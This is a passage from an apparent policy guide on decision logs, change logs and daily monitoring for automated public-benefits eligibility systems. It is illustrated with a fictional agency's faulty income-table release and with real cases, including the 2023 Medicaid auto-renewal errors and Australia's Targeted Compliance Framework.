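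Version numbers identify the rules release, the income table and, where the agency uses them, the model, prompt and score threshold. They link a case to the change log. The release number alone may not be enough, because staff may be able to load a new income table without a new release. Without version numbers in the log, an auditor has to guess the rules from the date, and the guess will be wrong if some offices updated later than others.

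Intermediate results are the figures the system calculates on the way to its answer, such as monthly income and the limit for the household's size. They let an auditor find the step that went wrong. For example, a parent of two might submit two pay stubs for $1,350 each. If the employer pays twice a month, the parent earns $2,700 a month, which is under the correct limit of $2,900. If the system assumes that the employer pays every two weeks, it counts 26 payments a year instead of 24 and calculates a monthly income of $2,925, which is over the limit. The parent would get a denial for excess income that looked just like one caused by release 42, but the agency would have to fix a different error. A rules engine may also stop at the first test a household fails. The log should then show that the later tests did not run, or staff who reopen the case might assume that the household passed them.

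The output is the software's decision or recommendation, including any benefit amount, and the reason code gives the ground for it in a standard form, so that the agency can count decisions by reason. If each eligibility test has its own code, an analyst could quickly see that denials for excess income had risen among three-person households, whereas a single code for "not eligible" would require opening the files one by one. A tool that only flags cases needs a log entry for every case it checks, including those it does not flag. Otherwise, nobody can work out how often the tool missed an error or whether it checked a particular case.

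The log entry for a staff action needs the caseworker's identity, role and employer, what they did and when, and their reason if they overrode the system. The log also needs an entry when the caseworker agrees with the system. If it holds only overrides, the agency cannot tell whether a caseworker studied the file and agreed or nobody opened it. The agency also cannot calculate an override rate, because it does not know how many recommendations its staff considered.

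The agency should store a copy of the notice in the language it used, along with the address or online account it sent the notice to and whether delivery failed. A note that reads "letter sent" does not establish what the claimant learned. The notice may have given only "You do not meet program requirements" as the reason, which leaves the claimant nothing to check, or it may have listed the household's income as $2,700 and the limit as $2,500, which lets the claimant compare that limit with the one the agency publishes.

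If the agency later corrects a decision, it should add a new entry linked to the original, with the reason, the person responsible, any back payment and the new notice. If staff instead replace "denied" with "approved" in the original entry, the mistake disappears from the record, and anyone counting wrongful denials will count too few. A tamper-evident log would expose the change.

### Two draft standards

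Standards bodies are writing more general rules for logs, partly to help companies comply with the EU AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems record events automatically. *Artificial intelligence* (2025) is the draft of an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, from a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission.

The draft's typical log entry has a timestamp, a label for the component or person that generated it, a code for the type of event (such as a "user override event"), the data, and a severity rating. An agency could fit a whole decision log into this structure, but most of what matters in a benefits case, such as the income, the limit and the notice, would go into the general data field. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, the draft does not impose a fixed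 format, although an annex offers a sample data structure.

ISO/IEC 24970 sorts the events that trigger a log entry into three groups. Events from operation include software errors, outlier inputs, possible attacks, and users' requests and their outcomes. Events from automated monitoring include signs of bias, model drift, and kinds of input the system was not designed for. The third group, human oversight, covers manual interventions and audits.

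An agency that logged only errors, alerts and overrides could miss release 42 entirely and have no record of its 40 wrongful denials a day. The rules engine compares two numbers correctly, so there is no software error. An income of $2,700 is not an outlier, so it would not raise an alert, and a caseworker who accepts the denial has not overridden it. Logging the outcome of each user's request is most likely to capture the denials, if the agency treats an application as a request.

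The draft's list of information to log has a similar emphasis. According to VDE, logs must capture error codes, severity, retries, fallbacks and recovery steps, along with timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. An engineer would need all of this to repair a fault, but it leaves out most of what someone would need to appeal a denial.

The draft bases the choice of what to log mainly on risk. Logs must make it possible to trace connections between events only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. But the technical documentation has to explain and justify the criteria for choosing events. A benefits agency could ask to see those criteria before it signs a contract, and refuse to sign if they leave out the results of individual cases. ISO/IEC also warn that developers cannot fully know what is important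 to log until a system is running, which is a good reason for the contract to let the agency add fields later.

The European Committee for Standardization's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1) defines traceability, for the purposes of the AI Act, as the ability to reconstruct "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning" from automatic logs. The account is sufficient if a regulator or the provider can use it to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

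This test is narrower than asking whether a stranger could understand the case. It concerns the system rather than the household, and it doesn't require an account that an appeal judge or a claimant could follow. Suppose release 42 were an AI system and the vendor had shipped the old income table as part of it. The logs would show the system working as released, which could satisfy the definition even while the agency was wrongly denying 40 households a day.

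Other parts of the draft are more useful to a benefits agency. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not happen, so it would cover a notice the system failed to send. Its definition of harm includes interference with fundamental rights, whether or not the person affected is aware of it. If a possible harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs long enough to identify and attribute the harm, which could be much longer than the Act's six-month minimum. It is debatable whether a wrongful denial would qualify as irreversible, because back payments can replace the money but cannot undo an eviction or missed meals.

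The drafts are meant to work together. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one fits it into the AI Act. If the EU later cites the European standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it will be presumed to meet the Act's corresponding requirements. This presumption would not cover benefits law, so an agency might still need to require more in its contract.

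Neither standard appears to have been published by early December 2026. The international one had reached its final-draft stage by June, but in November DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a listing by Germany's national standards body, still showed it as a project, with only the December 2025 draft on sale. The European draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and in July Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed both standards as under development. The European standard is forecast to be published on 30 May 2027. If it meets that date, providers will have about six months to apply it before most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems begin.

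### What language models add

The record for a rules engine can be fairly short, because anyone with the inputs and the rules can work out the result again. The record for a language model should be fuller. For each case file the model reads, the agency should keep the prompt, the retrieved documents, the model identifier, the settings and the full output.

The recorded prompt has to be the exact text the model received, with the household's details filled in, not just the template. Retrieved documents are the pages or passages that a search tool selected for the model to read. If the search missed a page with a second pay stub, the model might report that income was missing. An auditor could trace that error to the search only by seeing what the model had received.

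The model identifier should give the exact version, since a product name can cover several versions over time. The name of a platform, such as the Vertex AI service that Michigan uses, is even less informative. The settings include the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, and any limit on the answer's length, which could cut off a list of discrepancies.

The full output includes failed attempts and anything the caseworker's screen did not display. When a tool converts a paragraph from the model into a simple flag, the log should hold both, because the conversion can go wrong too.

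Even with all of this, a repeat run can differ from the original. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness, but small differences in how the vendor's computers group their calculations can still change a word, which may then change everything after it.

Replaying a case can therefore confirm what a rules engine did, but it can only indicate what a language model tends to do. If an auditor runs a case file through the same model 100 times and gets a flag in 70 of the runs, a flag was likely on the day of the decision. The auditor still needs the stored output to know whether there was one.

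### Explanations and causes

A case reader can also write an explanation of its flag, for example that the employer's name on a pay stub differs from the one on the application. The explanation is useful because a caseworker can check it against the documents, but it is weak evidence of what caused the flag. A language model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, and nothing guarantees that the explanation describes the calculations that led to the flag.

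An auditor can get better evidence by changing one thing in the file at a time and rerunning the model. Suppose the model flags the original file in 70 of 100 runs. The auditor makes the employer's names match, and the model still flags it in 68. The auditor then restores the names and deletes an old caseworker's note about a past overpayment, and the model flags it in five. The note had a large effect on the flag, although the explanation never mentioned it, while the names had little or none. This result applies only to that file and model version, and the auditor can run the test only while that version is still available.

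Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. That text is worth storing because it can affect what the model answers, but it may leave out important influences on the answer. Vendors sometimes provide only a summary of it.

A reason code from a rules engine is more trustworthy in this respect. In a properly built engine, the comparison that finds that $2,700 is more than $2,500 both produces the denial and sets the code. The log should therefore keep explanations written by a model in a separate field, labelled as such. The difference is especially important for notices. If a caseworker relies on a flag and copies the model's explanation into a denial letter, the parent may use the appeal to dispute a point that had little to do with the flag.

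### What developers log in practice

In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) studied what developers of machine-learning software record. Their subject was continuous auditing, which replaces periodic checks of a system with ongoing ones. They selected 20 software libraries that help developers with privacy, fairness, explainability or security, then found 85 substantial GitHub projects that appeared to take these principles into account.

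The researchers counted 5,733 places where the projects' code called one of the libraries. Privacy libraries accounted for 5,120 (89.3%) and fairness libraries for 118 (2.1%). Because these figures count calls rather than projects, a few projects that use a privacy library heavily could explain much of the gap.

They also randomly sampled 382 of 44,877 online discussions of problems and requests in a wider group of machine-learning projects. Only 31 (8.1%) concerned any of the four principles. Finally, they emailed a survey to 2,735 contributors to the 85 projects and received 22 replies, from 13 researchers, six machine-learning engineers and three data scientists. This 0.8% response rate is too low to show what developers in general think.

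Foalem and colleagues found that developers commonly log how well a model performs but do not log measures of fairness, privacy or explainability. The missing measures included SHAP values, which estimate how much each input raised or lowered a model's score. The researchers proposed a list of measures that developers should log and used a survey to refine it.

This gap is more surprising because many of the projects studied already used libraries designed to measure such things. But open-source projects may not be typical of benefits software, which must meet legal requirements for records. The study also deals mainly with measurements of models rather than records of individual cases, so an agency could log everything on the list and still be unable to explain why it denied benefits to a particular household.

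Some of the missing measures would be easier to recover than others. An agency with a good decision log could calculate denial rates for different groups years later, as long as it had recorded each applicant's group. But calculating SHAP values requires the model itself, which the vendor may have retired by the time of an audit. An agency that uses a risk score should therefore consider storing the SHAP values with each score.

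### A complete record of one denial

The parent with two children who earns $2,700 a month applied to the fictional agency on 2 October, the day after release 42 went live. A complete record of the denial might look like this, with local times.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | Case 48213; decision 48213-07; separate numbers for the parent and each child |
| Time | Rules engine ran on 6 October at 10:42:07 (UTC−4) |
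| Inputs | Three people, from the application of 2 October; two September pay stubs for $1,350 each, uploaded on 2 October, with images; paid twice a month, from the application; employer's wage record of $2,700 for September, obtained on 5 October |
| Versions | Release 42; income table 17 |
| Intermediate results | Monthly income: 2 × $1,350 = $2,700; limit for three people: $2,500; income test failed by $200; later tests not run |
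| Output and reason code | Deny; "income over limit for household size" |
| Case-reading tool | Ran at 10:42:31; no discrepancies found; prompt, retrieved documents, model version, settings and full output stored |
| Staff action | Caseworker 117, a state employee, opened the file at 11:05:10 and accepted the denial at 11:09:42; no override |
| Notice | Letter in English, sent on 7 October, giving the income of $2,700, the limit of $2,500 and instructions for appealing; copy stored; not returned |
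| Later correction | None yet |

An auditor who had never seen the case could use this record to rule out several explanations. The images of the pay stubs match the figures, so the software did not misread them. The system multiplied the pay by two, so it had the right pay schedule, and it counted all three people. The caseworker had the file open for about four and a half minutes, which is long enough for a careful review but does not prove that one took place. The remaining possibility is that the system used the wrong limit.

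The record alone doesn't show that $2,500 is the wrong limit. But if the auditor compared it with the record of a similar household approved on 30 September, the older record would show a limit of $2,900 from table 18. The fact that the table number had gone down instead of up would be a strong clue, and the auditor could check the change log for the cause. The parent might notice the error sooner, since the letter gives the limit and the agency publishes the correct one.

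The case-reading tool missed the mistake because it checked whether the documents agreed with the application, and they did. The caseworker saw accurate income figures, a failed income test and a clean result from the AI tool, so the extra check may even have made the denial look more reliable.

When the agency discovers the error, it can add a correction under a new event number, leaving the original denial in the log. The new entry might record that a supervisor reversed decision 48213-07 because table 17 was out of date, ran the remaining tests, approved benefits from 2 October and sent a new notice.

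### How much storage the log needs

Records like this take up little space. The agency makes 2,000 decisions a day, or 500,000 in a year of 250 working days. If each record is 50 kilobytes, enough for roughly 8,000 words of plain text, a year of records takes up 25 gigabytes. Ten years of records would take up 250 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary laptop.

Language models and scanned documents increase the total. If the case-reading tool receives 40 pages of text per case, at 3,000 characters a page, storing that text adds 120 kilobytes to each record and brings the year's total to 85 gigabytes. Storing ten scanned pages of 200 kilobytes each would add 2 megabytes per case, or a terabyte a year. The agency should already have those scans in its case files, so the log can refer to them instead of storing copies, as long as nobody deletes or replaces the originals while the log depends on them.

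Storage cost is therefore a poor reason to leave out a field. ISO/IEC point to other drawbacks of logging, including added complexity and slower performance. An agency with an old mainframe might spend far more on reprogramming it to record intermediate results than on storing them. A detailed log also puts a household's wages, address and family details in one place, where a thief or a curious employee could find them.

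## Recording changes to models, rules and policy settings

The decision log for the parent with two children contains the $2,500 limit and the number of the table it came from. An auditor needs the change log to find out why the agency was using that table on 6 October. Changes to things other than income tables can also alter a decision while the household's facts stay the same, and some of these changes can happen without anyone at the agency knowing.

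### What can change an outcome

| What changes | Who changes it | How the agency learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | Legal staff follow bills and new laws |
| Guidance | Federal or state program officials | Memos and letters, which a named employee should read |
| Income tables | A government agency sets the limits; agency or vendor staff load them | Usually an annual memo |
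| Rule code | Agency programmers or a contractor | Release notes and a comparison of the old and new code |
| Model weights | The vendor or the agency's data scientists | Retraining records or a notice from the vendor |
| Risk thresholds | Agency managers or the vendor | A saved history of the settings |
| Prompts | Agency staff or the vendor | Saved versions of each prompt |
| Data feeds | The organization that supplies the data | A notice from the supplier, or checks on incoming data |
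| Vendor updates | The company that supplies the software, model or hosting | A notice, if the contract requires one, or regular tests |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it turns a case into a score or text. A risk threshold is the score at which the system flags a case. Staff can often edit thresholds and prompts on a settings screen, so these changes are easy to leave out of a change log. A manager who lowers a threshold from 80 to 70 may send hundreds more households for review without any software release.

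A change in a data feed can be even harder to notice. Suppose a wage database switches from reporting monthly pay to reporting pay every two weeks but keeps the same field name. The parent's $2,700 a month would arrive as about $1,246, and the system would treat the household as much poorer than it is, even though the agency's rules, code and models had not changed. Checks on incoming data could catch this, for example by comparing the average wage with the previous month's. To detect changes in a vendor's model, staff can run the same case files through the tool every week and see whether the flags change.

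Official sources are sometimes wrong. In November 2025, USDA sent states tables for paying partial food aid benefits. CBPP modeled USDA's calculation with data on household income and expenses and filed its findings in court. Later that day, USDA told the court it was fixing an error and had worked on new guidance and tables, according to Axios' *What SNAP beneficiaries are getting in November* (2025). A state could have loaded the original tables correctly and still calculated the wrong benefits. The change log, like the decision log, should therefore hold a copy of what the agency received instead of a link.

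### From request to release

A change should start with a written request that cites its legal source, such as a section of a statute or a memo, and explains how staff interpreted it. Changes that have no legal source, such as a new screen layout, should not alter who qualifies. A request to fix a bug that affects eligibility should cite the rule that the old code broke.

The log then needs to name the author and the approver, who should be different people, and list everything the release changes. Software should generate that list by comparing the new release with the old one, because the author will describe only the changes they meant to make. For tables, the list should show the old and new values side by side. A release note from Nebraska's health and human services department (Nebraska DHHS, 2023) did this for payment standards that took effect on 1 September 2023. It gave the new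 figure for licensed assisted living as $1,367 and the previous one as $1,356. A reviewer who sees both values would probably question a limit that fell by $400.

Next, staff test the new release by running past applications from the decision log through both it and the current release, then listing every household whose outcome differs. Before the test, they should write down which outcomes they expect to change. If the income limit for three people is rising from $2,900 to $3,000, some households of three with incomes between those figures should move from denial to approval, and no other results should change. Staff should hold the release until someone explains any unexpected difference, or the absence of an expected one, which could mean that the new table never loaded.

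If a fault affects 2% of applications, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing no affected cases (0.98 to the 50th power), and a sample of 200 has about a 2% chance. Even a sample of 2,000 would miss a fault that affects one household in 10,000 about 82% of the time. Staff should therefore add invented cases close to each limit and for unusual households, such as one in which a grandparent is raising a child.

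Language models need a different comparison because their answers vary from run to run. Staff can run the old version twice to measure the normal variation. If 3% of its flags differ between those runs and 9% differ between the old and new versions, the change probably had an effect.

Some changes require advance notice to the federal government. After approval, staff release the change and record the exact time it went live, or several times if offices switch on different days. Staff then confirm that the production system, which decides real cases, is using the approved version, because someone can install the wrong file even after a release passes every test. The simplest check is to compare the limits used in the first few real decisions with those in the approved table. After that, alerts can flag later problems.

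The agency should also keep the previous release ready to reinstall. Reinstalling it is a change that needs its own entry, since it can undo other updates that arrived in the newer release. It also does not correct wrong decisions that households have already received. The agency may be unable to restore an earlier version of a vendor's language model if the vendor has retired it.

Models that update themselves do not fit this procedure well, because each retraining is a model change that may happen without anyone requesting or approving it. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, proposes a design for uses such as benefit eligibility in which a language model reads the documents and a separate, inspectable probability model does the reasoning. The second model's structure would stay fixed while in use, and any revision would require authorization and documentation. An agency could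 apply the same rule to an ordinary risk score by not letting it retrain in production.

### Why a change needs two dates

The change log should record both the date a rule takes legal effect and the date the system begins to apply it, because the two can differ. Suppose the fictional agency's monthly income limit for a three-person household rises from $2,900 to $3,000 on 1 January, but staff don't load the new table until 12 January. The table below shows how the system would treat four such households that each earn $2,950 a month.

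| Decision date | Benefit month | Limit applied | Limit in law | What the agency should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 December | December | $2,900 | $2,900 | Nothing; the denial was correct |
| 6 January | January | $2,900 | $3,000 | Reopen the denial and pay what it owes |
| 14 January | January | $3,000 | $3,000 | Nothing; the approval was correct |
| 14 January | December | $3,000 | $2,900 | Review the approval; the household did not qualify that month |

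If the log showed only that the system began using the new limit on 12 January, the denial on 6 January would look correct. If it showed only that the limit took effect on 1 January, an auditor would assume that the system was already using it on 6 January. With both dates, the agency can search the decision log for the affected households instead of waiting for them to appeal.

The mistake in the last row happens when a system uses whichever table staff loaded most recently. A better design keeps every table with its legal start and end dates and uses the one in effect for the benefit month. Staff can then correct an old case using the limit that applied at the time.

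A change can enter the system before or after it takes legal effect. Massachusetts DTA's *Annual Cost-of-Living Adjustments (COLA) and Standard Utility Allowances Change* (2021), a notice to the state's benefits staff, scheduled October's new food aid amounts for processing over the weekend of 17 September. In 2025, the legal change came first, when new work requirements for food aid took effect on 4 July, the day President Trump signed them into law. Agri-Pulse reported that an official of a group representing state agencies said this was hard for every state.

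The system date can also differ from one household to another. Connecticut's eligibility system applies new food aid limits automatically, usually in October, but skips pending applications and cases in override, according to the Connecticut Department of Social Services' *Mass Changes*. It then lists the skipped cases for staff to handle. The change log should include that list and the date staff finished it. Otherwise, the update will look complete before staff have handled the skipped cases.

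Overrides can cause problems long after staff have forgotten them. In early 2020, some states used manual overrides to stop their systems from ending people's Medicaid coverage during the pandemic. Those overrides later prevented automatic renewals for some people, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2024). An override that applies to many cases therefore needs its own entry in the change log, with an owner and an end date.

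### The change-log entry for release 42

In the fictional agency, table 18 and its $2,900 limit took legal effect on 1 July. Release 42 was supposed to fix the layout of addresses on notices, but a contractor built it from an old copy of the software that still contained table 17. A complete entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Release 42 replaces release 41 |
| Stated purpose | Correct the layout of addresses on notices |
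| Legal source | None; no effect on eligibility expected |
| Differences found by software | Notice template 9 → 10; income table 18 → 17 |
| Changed values | Monthly limit for three people: $2,900 → $2,500 |
| Legal dates | Table 17 expired on 30 June; table 18 in force since 1 July |
| Author | Contractor's developer D14, 24 September |
| Approver | Agency release manager M3, 28 September |
| Tests | Printed 20 sample notices; ran no eligibility cases |
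| Live in production | 1 October, 00:05 (UTC−4) |
| Confirmed in production | Release number checked; income limits not checked |
| Way back | Release 41 stored and ready to reinstall |

Anyone who reads the whole entry can see the error. The release changed an income limit with no legal source and installed a table that had expired three months earlier. The manager approved it anyway, perhaps after reading only the stated purpose. A good change log would help an auditor find the cause in minutes, but it would not have protected the 40 households affected each day.

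A test on past cases would have caught the error. If the agency had run the 2,000 applications it decided on 15 September through both releases, release 41 would have denied 400 and release 42 would have denied 440. The expected number of changed outcomes was zero, so the 40 differences would have blocked the release automatically, regardless of what the manager had read. All 40 would have been three-person households failing the income test, which would have pointed to the income table as the source.

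An even simpler check uses one invented household of three with an income of $2,900. The household should pass the income test but would fail it under release 42.

### Policy triggers and changes that never happen

A log normally records only what happens, so to notice that something has not happened, the agency has to write down in advance what it expects. For policy triggers that affect everyone, it can keep a calendar in the change log. Each entry would give the event, its legal source, its due date, the person responsible, and the evidence needed to close the entry.

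Agencies often have enough warning to do this. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP FY 2026 Cost-of-Living Adjustments* (2025), a memo dated 13 August, announced income limits that took effect seven weeks later, on 1 October. An agency could have opened a calendar entry when the memo arrived and closed it only after finding a real decision that used the new limit. Agencies should already have an entry open for the coming change to Medicaid renewals. From 1 January 2027, states must renew most adults in Medicaid's adult group every six months, according to NASDDDS's *CMS Guidance on 6 Month Redeterminations*, a summary by an association of state disability agencies.

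The calendar matters because a missed update can leave the statistics unchanged. Suppose nobody at the fictional agency loads the $3,000 limit due on 1 January. The agency keeps denying 20% of applications, as it did in December, even though some of those denials are now wrongful. Until someone complains or appeals, the overdue calendar entry may be the only sign of the fault in the agency's records.

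The same method works for triggers that concern one household. If a family's renewal is due in March, its decision log should contain a renewal event in March, and a nightly search can list the families without one. GAO found that a system defect in California kept about 175,000 people on Medicaid after they should have lost coverage. In Texas, system errors ended coverage for about 100,000 eligible people. Some of them had returned their renewal forms, but the system ended their coverage without processing the forms. A search for forms with no later processing event could have found those cases.

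The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes Australian software that was not updated to reflect a change in the law. The software is part of a system that penalizes unemployed people who miss required tasks, such as appointments. Before April 2022, the law said officials "must" reduce or cancel the payments of someone who repeatedly missed tasks without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may," so officials had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate. But when staff recorded that a person in the final penalty stage had no reasonable excuse, the system still canceled the payment automatically. It did this to 964 people before the employment department paused these cancellations in July 2024.

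A calendar entry might not have prevented this, because the employment department believed that the amendment merely reflected existing practice, and its staff could have closed the entry with "no system change needed." Services Australia, which ran the payments, had asked about the change of wording in April 2021 but could not give the Commonwealth Ombudsman any record of how it had reached its conclusion. The entry would have helped only if someone had to compare each changed word with the matching step in the software. The comparison would have shown that the system canceled the payment without giving anyone a chance to decide.

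Routine quality checks missed the problem too. Services Australia checked whether legislation supported its decisions but assumed the automatic cancellations were lawful. Outside lawyers raised the issue in September 2023 while advising the department on something else. The department then took almost ten months to pause the cancellations, although it had received draft legal advice in March 2024. Both agencies have accepted the investigation's seven recommendations, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025).

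### The 2023 Medicaid renewal error

During the pandemic, Congress gave states extra money on the condition that they kept people enrolled in Medicaid. Enrollment rose from 63.8 million in February 2020 to 86.2 million in February 2023. The condition ended on 31 March 2023, and states began checking everyone's eligibility again.

Federal rules require a state to first try to renew a person's Medicaid coverage automatically, using data it already has, such as wage records. If the data are not sufficient, the state sends the person a form. The state must do this separately for each person because people in one household can face different income limits. In most states the limit for adults is at or below 133% of the federal poverty level, while the median state limit for children is 255%, according to *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level*, a 2023 letter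 to states from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs Medicaid with them.

If a parent and two children have an income of 180% of the poverty level, the children still qualify in most states even if the parent doesn't. A correct system would renew the children automatically and send a form about the parent. The faulty systems tested the household as a unit, so the parent's result prevented the children's automatic renewal. The state sent a form covering all three people, and if nobody returned it, all three lost coverage.

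The US Digital Service, a federal technology team, first noticed the fault in several states' systems while helping them with technical problems, according to its *Individual/household determinations*. The wider problem became known in August 2023, when a CMS investigation found that several states were testing eligibility by household, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto-Renewal Errors* (2023). States had been removing people from Medicaid since April.

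On 30 August CMS ordered every state to test its renewal logic and report any problems by 13 September. States with the fault had to stop ending coverage over missing paperwork for anyone the fault might affect, restore coverage from the date it ended, and fix their systems. If a state could not quickly identify which members of a household the fault had affected, it had to reinstate the whole household. This protected people from the consequences of poor records, but it meant covering some who might not qualify.

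By 21 September, 30 states (including Washington, D.C.) had reported the fault, and nearly 500,000 people were due to regain coverage, according to CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023). GAO later reported 29 states and about 420,000 people, all of whom had their coverage back by January 2024. Fifteen of the states reinstated fewer than 5,000 people each, and two reinstated more than 50,000 each. One state corrected the fault before anyone lost coverage.

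Pennsylvania had trouble identifying who had lost coverage. Spotlight PA (2023) reported that the state first gave federal officials the maximum number of households the fault could have affected, and was still working out the actual number in October. The state's system could not renew people individually, so caseworkers checked income data by hand.

States and federal officials also disagreed about whether there had been an error. Mueller reported in *State, feds differ on explaining why 100,000 Nevadans lost Medicaid coverage* that Nevada restored coverage to about 114,000 people but attributed the change to "updated guidance," while federal officials called the problem a glitch. Illinois officials told GAO that they had programmed the system to test households because they had not read the federal guidance as requiring individual checks.

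The dispute is over when the individual test became a legal requirement. If that happened in August 2023, earlier terminations followed the rules in force at the time. CMS maintained that the test was already required, which would mean the systems had been wrong since the states built them. The federal case is stronger, since the regulation already required states to renew "the individual" when they had enough information. But the states have a point about oversight. Kate McEvoy of the National Association of Medicaid Directors told members in a blog post, quoted by Mueller, that some states had worked with federal officials to certify their systems without anyone noticing the problem. A change-log entry showing how Illinois had interpreted the rule, and who approved that interpretation, would have given a federal reviewer something specific to question.

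The federal review also relied on states to assess themselves. Florida and Texas reported that they were testing individuals correctly, and the Georgetown Center for Children and Families noted that Texas was completing hardly any automatic renewals. CMS now asks states for evidence of how their renewal processes work, including the manual steps. CMS says all states must demonstrate compliance with the renewal rules by 31 December 2026.

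Comparing an old release with a new one would not have caught this fault, because both would have tested households and given the same wrong answers. USDS guidance suggests a better test. Before each month's renewals, staff load real data into a separate copy of the system, run the renewals there, and look for people whose benefits the system would wrongly end. They renew those people in the real system before the actual run. The search works only if someone has determined the right answers without using the faulty code.

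### Rules as code and the CalFresh study

Independent answers could come from a second version of the rules, written directly from the law. The "rules as code" movement wants governments to write laws in a form computers can run, ideally while drafting them. An agency could then compare its rules engine with an official version instead of relying on a contractor's reading of the statute. This would suit income limits and household definitions but be much harder for a rule like Australia's, which requires an official to judge what is appropriate.

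Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, tested a way to check whether the reason in a benefits notice could legally justify the decision. They applied it to CalFresh, California's food aid program. OpenAI's o1 model translated the program's regulations into logical rules, each with a citation. One rule was that a household is ineligible if its gross income exceeds the limit for its size. The model also translated the reason in each notice, and a solver program then checked whether the rules, facts, reason and decision could all be true together.

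The researchers used 50 decisions from the state's public registry of appeals, ten each about income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. In one of them, a San Diego man had lost his benefits because his monthly income of $2,678.41 was over the limit for one person. The solver found that the reason supported the decision. To create a failure, the researchers reversed the outcome, so that the agency approved him because his income was too high. The solver found the contradiction and identified the income rule. Reversing all 50 decisions this way gave the researchers 100 tests.

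The solver gave the expected answer in about 98% of tests, with perfect results in every category except student status, where it got 90%. It was less precise in identifying which regulation a faulty decision broke. This was measured with an F1 score, which combines the share of the right regulations that the solver found with the share of the regulations it named that were right. Scores ranged from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship, where 1 is perfect. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla report that the solver consistently named the expected regulation. If so, a score of 0.51 means that roughly two of every three regulations it named in the income cases were extra.

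These results show that the method can detect a direct contradiction, such as approving someone because their income is too high, but real agencies seldom make that mistake. More often they use the wrong limit, miscount the household or misread a pay stub, and the study did not test for these mistakes. It also used only cases that depended on a single regulation, and nobody has tried the system inside an agency. The researchers acknowledge that their rules leave out discretion and many exceptions, and that errors in translating a notice can carry through to the result.

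Whether the method would catch the error in release 42 depends on where it gets the income limit. In the San Diego example, the researchers took the limit from the case documents. If the agency took it from the parent's notice, the solver would calculate that $2,700 is more than $2,500 and accept the denial. It would catch the error only if someone had separately entered the correct limit of $2,900 and kept it up to date, so the checking system would need its own change log.

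## Monitoring the system while it runs

Testing a release before it goes live catches some faults, but others reach real households. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* that test results can become outdated when the data or the model changes after deployment, so the system may need monitoring or reassessment. For a benefits agency, monitoring mostly means counting entries in the decision log every day and comparing the counts with their normal levels. An agency that counted denials by household size would almost certainly notice release 42's fault on the first day, but one that watched only the total might miss it for more than a week.

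### What to watch and what each measure misses

| Measure | Available | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denials | Same day | A wrong limit or a broken rule | Faults in small groups; wrongful denials offset by wrongful approvals |
| Terminations | Same day | A renewal run that wrongly ends coverage | Faults hidden by the usual peak at the end of the month |
| Processing time | Same day | Stuck queues and failed bots | Fast, wrong decisions; cases still waiting |
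| Overrides | Same day | Staff disagreement with a tool | Errors that staff don't notice |
| Data-match failures | Same day | A broken feed or a changed format | Successful matches to the wrong person |
| Flags per group | Same day | A tool that singles out some groups | Whether the flags are correct |
| Appeals and reversals | Weeks to months | Errors that a judge has confirmed | Households that never appeal |
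| Random case reviews | Days to months | The share of decisions that are wrong | Rare errors; mistakes the reviewers share |

The same-day measures can signal a possible problem, but they don't measure the error rate. Denials could rise because the system has a fault or because a large local employer has raised wages. To find the error rate, someone has to work out the right answer in individual cases, which takes time.

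Appeals are too few and arrive too late to warn an agency of a problem. If 5% of denied households appeal, the fictional agency normally receives 20 appeals from each day's denials. Release 42 would raise that to 22, spread over the following weeks or months. A reversal is strong evidence that the agency made a mistake, but the appeal figures would omit the 38 wrongly denied households that didn't appeal.

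The agency can get a faster estimate by reviewing a few random denials every day instead of waiting months for the official food aid sample. Under release 42, 40 of each day's 440 denials (9%) are wrongful. A reviewer who checks ten random denials a day has a 61% chance of finding at least one of these on the first day and a 94% chance by the third. Checking ten random applications of all kinds would give only an 18% chance on the first day. The reviewer has to take the income limit from the official memo, because the wrongful denials all look correct against the limit in the system.

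Counting flags per group is difficult when an agency doesn't record ethnicity or migration background. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) tested a partial solution on a risk profile that the Dutch student-grant agency used from 2012 to 2023. The profile scored more than 350,000 students and contributed to indirect discrimination. Software grouped similar students without using demographic data and looked for groups with unusually many "high risk" labels. Students in the most affected group lived close to their parents and were more often in vocational education and more often aged 15–18 or 25–50. Staff can use a result like this to decide which groups to investigate, but they need other data to find out whether the profile disadvantages people of a particular background.

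### Control limits for the denial rate

A control chart plots a rate each day against limits that mark the edge of ordinary variation. For a proportion, such as the share of applications denied, the usual limits are:

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the normal rate and n is the number of decisions that day. The square root is the standard deviation, or sigma, which measures how much the daily rate typically varies by chance. With p at 20% and n at 2,000, sigma is about 0.9 percentage points, so the limits are about 17.3% and 22.7%. If nothing is wrong, the rate falls outside them on about one day in 370. The lower limit matters too, because a sudden fall in denials could mean the system has stopped applying a test.

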